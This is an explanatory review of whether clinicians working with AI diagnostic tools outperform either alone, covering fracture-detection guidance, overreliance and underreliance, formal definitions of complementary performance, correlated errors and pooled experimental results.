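# Complementary Team Performance in Medicine: When Clinicians and AI Outperform Either Alone, and Why Users Misjudge Where the AI Fails

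## How clinicians work with AI advice

Researchers hope that a person and an AI system making a decision together will be more accurate than either alone, a result called complementary team performance. In medicine, the person is a doctor, nurse or radiographer, and the AI is usually software that reads an image or a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis. A weaker result, augmentation, requires only that the clinician does better with the AI than without it. Even with augmentation, the AI alone might have diagnosed more patients correctly than the team did.

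In most clinical uses, the clinician makes the final decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls this AI-advised human decision making and describes it as a cycle that a clinician repeats with each new patient.

### One decision, from X-ray to report

Suspected fractures in urgent care are a good example of the cycle. The steps here follow *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatments and devices. NICE allowed the health service to use four of these technologies while their makers gather more evidence.

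A woman falls on her outstretched hand and goes to an urgent care centre. A nurse or doctor examines her wrist and requests an X-ray, which a radiographer takes. AI software analyses the image and marks a suspected fracture, or marks nothing. The clinician on duty considers the image and the software's output alongside the examination and the patient's history, then decides whether to treat a fracture or send her home. In doing so, the clinician accepts or overrides the AI's suggestion.

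Later a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer writes the definitive report. NICE recommends that this happen before the patient leaves, but clinical experts told its committee that the report can take days or weeks. Clinicians miss fractures on X-rays, or diagnose them late, in around 3% to 10% of cases. A patient who goes home with an undiagnosed fracture may next see a family doctor or physiotherapist, so the clinician who made the mistake may not hear of it. In other parts of medicine, some diagnoses are never checked. For example, if a doctor judges a mole harmless and nobody removes it, no laboratory examines it. Outcome feedback means learning the correct answer after a decision, and with it whether the AI was right.

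Bansal and colleagues describe this cycle mathematically. In round *t*, the environment supplies an input *x*ₜ, here the X-ray. The AI suggests an action *h*(*x*ₜ), which may be wrong, and the human makes a decision *u*ₜ. The team then receives a reward *r*ₜ, which depends on that decision, the best possible action, and the time and other resources used. The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all rounds, *R* = *r*₁ + … + *r*_T. The model is deliberately crude. The human either trusts the suggestion or discards it, whereas a real clinician may let it shift their opinion only partly. The model also assumes that the reward arrives every time, which is optimistic, as the fracture clinic shows.

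### Three ways of dividing the work

Hospitals can arrange the meeting of clinician and AI differently, and the arrangement affects what each contributes.

The clinician can judge first and see the AI's answer afterwards. NICE's committee thought this order might keep staff from relying too much on the software, losing their own skill, and missing non-fracture conditions that the software does not check for. The clinician has to look at every case twice, but this also leaves a record of their unaided judgment.

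More conveniently, the clinician can see the image and the AI's output together, with the suspicious region already highlighted. This can shorten the search, but nobody knows what the clinician would have concluded without the highlight. AI systems that draft a whole report for a clinician to correct and sign work similarly, although *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, classifies them separately.

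The AI can also handle some cases by itself and pass the rest to a clinician. A deferral rule determines which of them answers in each case. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, point to research on chest X-rays in which software picks out the unremarkable images for automated reporting. They suggest that hospitals set the routing thresholds in advance and leave a grey zone for uncertain cases. In British fracture clinics, the software can only advise, because the regulations on medical radiation require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray.

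*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on decision support for clinicians, calls complementarity the ideal but says that many designs that offer a second opinion fall short of their aims in real clinical settings.

### Scoring the clinician, the AI and the team

A few measures recur in almost every study, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays, and the radiologist later reports a fracture in 200 of them. The AI's answers compare with the radiologist's reports as follows.

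| Radiologist's report | AI flags a fracture | AI flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No fracture | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the AI detects, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, here 760 of 800, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%. Accuracy can be misleading when a condition is uncommon. Software that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate here, because 800 of the 1,000 patients don't have the condition, but its sensitivity would be zero. Researchers score clinicians and teams the same way.

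All of these figures depend on the reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct when they score the answers. In the example it is the radiologist's report, which can be wrong. If 10 of the AI's 40 false alarms were real fractures that the radiologist missed, the AI was right about 950 patients, and the table understates its accuracy. The reference standard can also favour the AI. A clinical expert told NICE's committee that some fracture studies had included the AI's own result in the reference standard.

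A subgroup is a set of patients who share a feature such as age, sex, skin tone or body size. Suppose 40 of the 200 fractures are in patients with fragile bones, and the AI detects 24 of those 40 but 156 of the other 160. Its sensitivity is 60% in the subgroup and 97.5% outside it, a gap that the overall figure of 90% does not show. NICE found little evidence on how fracture software performs in children, in older people and in people with conditions that affect bone health. It also warned that accuracy might be lower for people from ethnic minority backgrounds.

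In one study that NICE considered, emergency physicians detected 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with the AI software BoneView. In another, sensitivity rose from 74% to 83% with similar software, RBfracture. None of the key studies found a fall in specificity. But the clinical experts said that the unaided readers had done worse than they would expect of clinicians in practice, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. The readers had also typically judged the X-rays without seeing the patient or the case notes.

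### Overreliance and underreliance

Clinicians may accept AI advice when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or reject it when it is right, which is called underreliance.

In the invented example, the AI is right about 940 patients and wrong about 60, with 20 missed fractures and 40 false alarms. A clinician who accepts every answer also gets 940 right. Suppose a more suspicious clinician overrides the AI for 30 of the 60 patients it gets wrong, but also for 50 of the 940 it gets right. The team then gets 940 + 30 − 50 = 920 right, fewer than the AI alone. If the clinician had overridden only 10 of the correct answers, the team would have gotten 960 right. Overriding the AI improves the total only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce.

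For any clinician working with an AI, we need to find out whether the pair performs better than either would alone, and whether the clinician can tell when to trust the AI for a particular patient.

There is reason for hope on both counts, because clinicians and AI often know different things. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient does not take the prescribed medicines, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the AI has the latest test results and trends. Yet much of the research cannot show even whether the team outperforms both of its members. The fracture studies above measure augmentation, because they compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, but only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

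### Clinical use in 2026

These questions had limited practical importance when few clinicians used AI. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

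Physicians' use of AI had spread further by the autumn. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a November survey by Doximity, which runs an online network for physicians. More than half of the respondents said they use AI daily, and their use was moving from administration towards support for clinical decisions, such as searching the medical literature. They still worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees.

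Unlike surveys, usage records do not depend on what people remember and admit to. The largest set comes from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an October 2026 account of research in the journal *JAMA*, reports that the platform's monthly active users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where advice is most welcome but where they are presumably also least equipped to notice that it is wrong.

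Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the same research, adds that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence. It also notes that the data cover only use, so they can't show whether the answers were right or whether patients fared better.

Regulators have also begun to consider how people and AI work together. Strong and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration's transparency principles for medical devices with machine learning include one on the performance of the human-AI team. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can monitor them and intervene.

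### From autopilots to diagnosis

People worried about misplaced trust in machines before medical AI existed, and engineers and psychologists first studied it in cockpits, on ships and in factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field two of its standard terms, "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, collected examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

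Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because they lack time or switching it on is too much trouble. Lee and See called trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They also wanted trust to have resolution, which means it rises and falls noticeably with the machine's capability. A doctor who trusts a 94% accurate AI equally for every patient is well calibrated on average but has no resolution, and will catch its mistakes only by luck.

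*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, describes how human-factors researchers and computer scientists long worked in parallel after machine learning reached medicine. Computer scientists focused on how trustworthy a system actually is, judging it mainly by the model's performance, while human-factors researchers focused on how trustworthy it seems to its users.

Two sets of experiments led by Gagan Bansal, then at the University of Washington, scored the decisions people made with an AI's help. In the 2019 experiments, people played a game with an imperfect AI adviser and scored higher when a simple rule described the adviser's errors. Bansal and colleagues used "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and "mental model" for the user's picture of that line.

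In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues reviewed studies in which people made better decisions with an AI that explained its advice. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better still. In a study of the risk of hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI, but the AI alone scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, and the teams outperformed both people and AI working alone. Explanations helped no more than simply showing the AI's confidence, and they made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong.

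## What it means for a team to beat both of its members

A clinician and an AI achieve complementary team performance when the team is more accurate than either member alone, or *A*(team) > max[*A*(clinician), *A*(AI)], where *A* is accuracy. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of loss, which can be any measure of error that suits the task, and requires the team's average loss to be strictly smaller than either member's.

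Augmentation requires only *A*(team) > *A*(clinician). If the clinician is better than the AI, any augmentation is also complementary performance. The two standards differ only when the AI is better, because the team can then outperform the clinician without outperforming the AI.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives an example from cardiology. Medical professionals classified electrocardiograms, first unaided and then with advice from a simulated AI. They were right 59% of the time alone and 66% with the advice. Comparing only those two figures shows a gain of seven points but leaves out the AI's own accuracy, which was 70%. The clinicians would have done better to copy the AI's answers.

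### Four kinds of case

To see how much a team could gain, we need to compare the clinician's and the AI's answers patient by patient. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals do this before adopting a large language model, and illustrate it with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases. The clinician and the model diagnose each case separately, and evaluators score both diagnoses against a reference standard.

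| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Total | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

The clinician alone scores 90.5% and the AI alone scores 92.5%. A team that chose the right answer whenever either of them had it would score 98.5%, because both are wrong on the remaining 1.5%.

Real teams choose less well. Let *a* be the share of the 8% (only the AI right) in which the team adopts the AI's answer, and *b* the share of the 6% (only the clinician right) in which it keeps the clinician's. If the team leaves agreed answers alone, its accuracy in per cent is

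84.5 + 8*a* + 6*b*.

A team that settles every disagreement by coin toss has *a* = *b* = 0.5 and scores 91.5%, less than the AI alone. A team with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5 scores 92.3%, which is augmentation but not complementary performance. A team with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5 scores 93.9% and beats both members.

A team can therefore beat both of its members only if they make different errors. If the clinician had also missed every case that the AI missed, the 6% cell would be empty and no way of choosing between their answers could beat the AI. But different errors are not enough, since the coin-tossing team has the same disagreements to work with as the perfect chooser and still doesn't beat both members.

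The formula also shows how well the team must choose. The team beats the AI when 6*b* > 8(1 − *a*), meaning its overrides correct more errors than they introduce. It beats the clinician when 8*a* > 6(1 − *b*), meaning that following the AI against the clinician's first judgment helps more often than it harms. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. They prove that a team that keeps the answers its members agree on beats both members if and only if it meets both conditions. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, Human Correction alone is enough.

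They checked the conditions against seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged first, saw the AI's answer, and then decided. The last two columns show how many times clinicians kept their own answer when the AI's differed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
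| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The team beat both members in three of the seven studies, the same three in which clinicians' overrides were right more often than wrong. In the other four, the AI was clearly the stronger member, and the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians relied on it too little. In the knee study, clinicians kept 202 of the 223 correct answers that the AI contradicted, but adopted only 46 of the 284 correct answers that the AI offered against their own. The other three studies show the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap" and suggest that a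 strong AI can erode clinicians' willingness to correct it. The table can't be used to estimate how often teams succeed in practice, because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI and the spinal study had only seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

Teams do sometimes change agreed answers. In the colorectal study, endoscopists corrected 245 of the 1,371 judgments that both they and the AI had first got wrong, but changed 173 of the 6,637 that both had got right to wrong answers. Hemmer and colleagues describe how a team might solve a case that both members get wrong. A radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no cancer, but the radiologist combines the AI's reasons with the patient's history and correctly diagnoses a benign tumour. So 98.5% is the most a team can achieve by choosing between its members' answers, and a team that works out a third answer can exceed it.

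### Why the errors coincide

In the hypothetical audit, the clinician and the AI are both wrong in 1.5% of cases, which is 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). Amoei and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% for the shared errors. This excludes 0.71%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Clinicians and AI make some of the same errors partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are hard to diagnose, and that the clinician and the AI each misdiagnose 40% of the hard cases and 4% of the easy ones, for a total of 76 errors each. If those errors were spread at random across all the patients, the two would share about 6. But even if they err independently within each group, they share about 17, of which 16 are hard cases. That is about three times as many.

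Errors can overlap even when they come from separate sources. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may also absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

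Some overlap in errors makes complementary performance harder but doesn't rule it out. With the two solo accuracies fixed, the perfect chooser would score 99.3% if the errors were independent, compared with 98.5% here. If every AI error were also a clinician error, it would score 92.5%, the same as the AI alone. The overlap here is twice the chance rate, but it lowers the perfect chooser's score by less than one point and leaves 14% of cases in which exactly one member is right.

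These figures describe the clinician and the AI before they interact, and interaction can make their errors more alike. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model answered either before or after the clinician. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a study from outside medicine, reports that people's errors were also more similar to the model's when it assisted them.

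The sizes of the four cells in hospitals are still largely unknown. Amoei and colleagues know of no published breakdown that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

### Different information and different capability

Hemmer and colleagues trace useful disagreement to two sources. The first is information asymmetry, where each member has information the other lacks. An AI that reads X-rays has only the image, while the radiologist may also have spoken to the patient and read the medical record. The second is capability asymmetry, where both have the same information but process it differently. Given the same X-ray, the AI may detect a faint variation that the radiologist misses, while the radiologist may recognise an unusual condition after seeing only a few examples of it.

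They tested each source in a non-medical experiment. In the first, 101 people estimated house prices with advice from an AI. Some also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. The final estimates of people who saw the photograph were off by $148,009 on average, compared with $163,080 for the AI alone. Without the photograph, people's average error was $160,095, not significantly better than the AI's.

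In the second experiment, 144 people classified distorted images with advice from one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on 26.7% of the images, but the researchers had trained one, the complementary AI, to do well on images that people find hard. People were wrong on 24.7% of the images with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the complementary one. The researchers chose the 15 images to bring out this contrast, so a clinic should not expect an effect that large. Still, the two AIs differed only in which images they got wrong.

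How much a clinician gains from an AI depends on how much of the AI's information is new to them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines an overlap coefficient, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. When λ is near 1, even a very accurate AI adds little, as when it summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read.

In their example of a rare disease, 100 of 100,000 patients are ill, and the clinician and the AI each detect 70% of them and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. The clinician alone flags 70 sick patients and 999 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the two err independently, they both flag the same 49 sick patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill. The second flag adds information that may justify treatment when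 one flag alone would not.

Suppose instead that the AI flags exactly the same patients as the clinician, because both rely on the same evidence. The second flag adds nothing, and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A clinician who treats the flags as independent will nevertheless believe it is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They prove, for a broad class of loss functions, that

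gain over the human alone = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it.

When the penalty is larger, the advice makes the human perform worse. In a model of correlation neglect, advice from a weak AI has this effect at intermediate overlap, and at high overlap the advised human is never the best option. The model also implies that if AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually performs best at any level of overlap. That conclusion assumes one specific bias that never diminishes with experience.

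Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use data to estimate how much better an ideal decision maker would do with both the human's decisions and the AI's output than with the human's decisions alone. They compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests as the reference standard. For every model, the AI output and the reports each contained useful information that the other lacked. This is evidence of room for complementary performance in real clinical data, but the analysis estimates what an ideal user could gain, and no clinician in it worked with the models.

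Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices with one of two almost equally accurate AIs. The AI with more complementary information reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, so people didn't use most of the extra information.

### Knowing which answer to trust

One member of a team often has the right answer, but going with the more confident member doesn't reliably select it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach outside medicine, with online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Working alone, the AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly. Only the humans were right on another 8.9%, so always choosing the right member would have scored about 78%. Choosing by confidence scored 69.3%. The model's confidence was about the same for wrong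 answers as for right ones, so it barely indicated when to ask a human.

Better confidence estimates would help, but they would not guarantee that a team beats both of its members. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules for turning the calibrated probabilities of two or more forecasters into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging the probabilities or following the most confident forecaster. It proves that every such rule does worse than the least accurate forecaster in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same forecaster.

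A calibrated member's confidence is accurate on average, but it may not be accurate in the cases where the two members disagree. Suppose an AI is 95% sure of its answer for each of 1,000 patients and, being calibrated, is wrong about 50. A clinician disagrees with it about 60 patients, including those 50. The AI is right about 95% of all the patients, but only 10 of the 60 on whom the clinician disagrees. The team can know this only if someone has recorded how the two perform together. The theorem makes one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated member who is completely certain, so one member could be limited to overruling the other's obvious mistakes.

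Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who does not know exactly how good the AI is. They ask when this person can use its estimates and be sure of not losing by it. Let δ be the weakest link between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person considers possible, γ the strongest possible link between the two sets of errors (both measured as covariances), and *n* the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. For numerical estimates, a safe and useful rule exists if and only if

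γ < δ*n*.

If human and AI errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and adding any reliably informative AI improves on the human alone. The more the errors coincide, the better the AI must be, or the worse the human, for the AI to help. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Rewording the models' instructions made the correlation negative in only one of twelve attempts. Byun and Wilder compare the team's result with the human alone, so even a negative γ guarantees only augmentation, in which the team beats the human but not necessarily the AI.

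All these results concern a fixed set of judges, usually two. In the fracture clinic, a nurse, a doctor, the software and a radiologist may each contribute to the decision. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that complementarity then also depends on who takes part and in what order.

### Is it the right target?

Some philosophers doubt that beating both members should be the goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the standard is purely relative. A clinician who is right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 58% of the time form a complementary team if together they are right 60% of the time, even though that is too low for making diagnoses. If the AI were perfect, no team could beat it, so a clinician who always deferred to it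 would fail the test despite getting every patient right. The measure also requires knowing the correct answers, so it can't guide the decision about the current patient. An overall gain can also hide a loss in one subgroup.

It also leaves out the clinician's time. In the hypothetical audit, the team, at 93.9% accuracy, correctly diagnoses 14 more patients per 1,000 than the AI alone. If the clinician spends two minutes on each patient, that is about 33 hours of work, or nearly two and a half hours for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worthwhile in cancer care but not in a clinic for minor sprains.

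Accuracy also counts serious and trivial errors equally. Suppose that each of the same team's 30 right overrides spares a patient a false alarm, and each of its 16 wrong ones misses a fracture. If a missed fracture does three times the harm of a false alarm, the overrides prevent 30 units of harm and cause 48, so the team is worse for patients than the AI alone even though it is more accurate.

Ferrario and colleagues accept these criticisms but keep the concept. In their view, a record of complementary performance is evidence that a way of working is reliable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. It belongs alongside other evidence, such as validation in the intended patients, results by subgroup, staff training and clear responsibility for mistakes. To account for cost, they propose a net gain, Δ − λ*c*, where Δ is the team's improvement over its better member, *c*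 is the cost of the interaction, and λ (unrelated to the overlap coefficient above) is the improvement an institution demands per unit of cost. The definition of complementary performance can also account for severity because it works with any loss function, including one that weights a missed fracture more heavily than a false alarm.

Accountability is harder to quantify. A team could outperform both of its members on every measure and still leave it unclear who is accountable to a patient it has harmed. Ferrario and colleagues leave that question to institutions. They also advise regulators against making complementarity a legal requirement, because developers would then optimise a yes-or-no score and neglect everything else. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* nevertheless recommends complementarity as an explicit goal for engineers, measured by the team's gain over the human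 or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

Comparing the team with the AI alone is useful even where the AI is not allowed to work alone. In British fracture clinics, for example, the choice is between clinicians with the software and clinicians without it, and measuring augmentation is enough to make that choice. But if the software alone would have scored higher than the clinicians using it, they are rejecting its correct answers more often than they are correcting its wrong ones. A study that measured only augmentation would not show this.

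## Whether clinicians with AI outperform clinicians or AI alone

On average, people working with an AI do better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two performs better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found this pattern in 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered many kinds of work, and medicine was only one of them.

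### Putting the experiments on one scale

The experiments measured different things, such as the accuracy of a decision, the size of an error or the quality of a piece of work. To average them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's average − comparison's average) ÷ *s*.

The comparison is either the human alone or whichever of the human and the AI does better alone. The standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely individual scores vary around their average. *J* is a small correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. With 25 people in each group, *J* is about 0.98. A positive *g* means the team did better than the comparison.

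Suppose unaided clinicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and clinicians with AI average 75%. Then *g* is about 0.5. If the clinicians' scores varied twice as much, the same five-point gain would give a *g* of 0.25. So *g* measures the size of a difference relative to the ordinary variation between clinicians, not how many more patients get the right diagnosis.

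The 106 experiments gave 370 effects because many tested several conditions. On the measures studied, teams of humans and AI did better on average than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, conventionally a medium to large effect), but slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in the second comparison came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

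### Why it matters which member is stronger

The most important of those differences was whether the human or the AI did better alone. The team outperformed both members when the human was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

The way decisions were made partly explains this. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A person who moves only partway towards the answers of a more accurate AI will improve but still do worse than the AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the human was stronger than the AI, the team did better than the human alone. That wouldn't happen if a team's score always lay between its members' scores.

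Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time in every task. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they did worse with the AI than it did alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The explanation fits these results, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody in these comparisons measured how well people judged the AI.

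If it is right, progress in AI makes complementary performance harder to reach, because a clinician who once outperformed the software becomes the weaker member of the team when the software improves enough.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose between a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis, the teams did worse on average than the better member alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but this result came from only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the AI filling in routine parts. In the decision experiments, the human and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between them. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Berger and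 colleagues later reanalysed the same body of work and drew attention to whether participants received outcome feedback.

### The update for generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The results below come from their 26 October 2026 data release, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

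| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects in that comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects in that comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the update is close to an independent repetition, and both show the same pattern. We can't conclude that the loss has grown, because the intervals overlap and the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results.

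The update's two averages also come from different sets of experiments. The 2024 analysis included only experiments that measured how the AI performed alone. The update included any that compared people with and without AI, which covered 451 experiments in 420 papers, but only 54 of those also measured the AI alone. Those 54 may be unusual. For instance, researchers might be more likely to report the AI's own score when it is high, which would make the average loss look larger than it is across all uses of generative AI.

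The first average combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a chatbot that helps someone finish a report sooner raises it just as one that helps a doctor find the right diagnosis does. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard statistical check found no sign of missing studies, but it can't rule them out.

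AI agents did almost all the work on the update. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, read the 2,403 that passed, and copied out the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. They will repeat the process as new studies appear, which makes it possible to keep up with a fast-growing literature. But an agent that misreads a table or mistakes one group for another puts a wrong number into the overall average, and one that rejects a relevant abstract excludes the study before its full text is read.

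Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different developer do the same. The model's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. That is reassuring, but as many as one paper in ten could still contain errors. The checks were also limited because the researchers did the human checking themselves and two models can make the same mistake. Random copying errors would be unlikely to reproduce the pattern from the earlier analysis, but errors that always ran in one direction would be more worrying.

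### Pooled results in medicine

Studies in medicine alone show much the same pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *npj Artificial Intelligence*) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but a clinician working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

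Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first and saw the output afterwards. This seems to count against the NICE committee's view that judging first might protect staff from relying too much on fracture software, but larger gains need not mean better judgment. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Judging first doesn't rule out complementary performance either. Clinicians judged first in all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, and in three of them the team outperformed both the clinicians and the AI alone.

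More medical evidence exists on whether clinicians perform better with AI than without it. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined ten studies that made this comparison. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1%, and average specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Among 1,000 suspicious lesions, of which 200 were cancers, clinicians with AI would find about 162 cancers instead of 150 and raise about 111 false alarms instead of 148. Professionals without dermatological training, such as family doctors, nurse practitioners and medical students, gained the most. Two-thirds of the studies the paper reviewed took place in experimental settings, often with images on a screen and no patient.

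These averages don't show how the software would have done alone, but one of the studies did make that comparison. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues had 302 people, nearly all of them medical professionals, classify images of pigmented skin lesions, first unaided and then with one of several kinds of support. Krakowski and colleagues report that clinicians supported by AI were more accurate than clinicians or AI alone. Complementary performance is therefore possible with real clinicians and a real algorithm, even if most studies don't find it.

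For large language models, the pooled evidence is still too limited to settle the question. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, found in a search up to June 2025. Only two reported the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation in a form that could be pooled. Across those two, clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74.

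At the lower end of that interval, using the model would reduce the number of correct answers clinicians give by more than 90%. The upper end is impossible for any clinician who is right more than about 3% of the time, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. An interval this wide gives almost no information about accuracy, and anyone quoting the 1.59 should include the interval.

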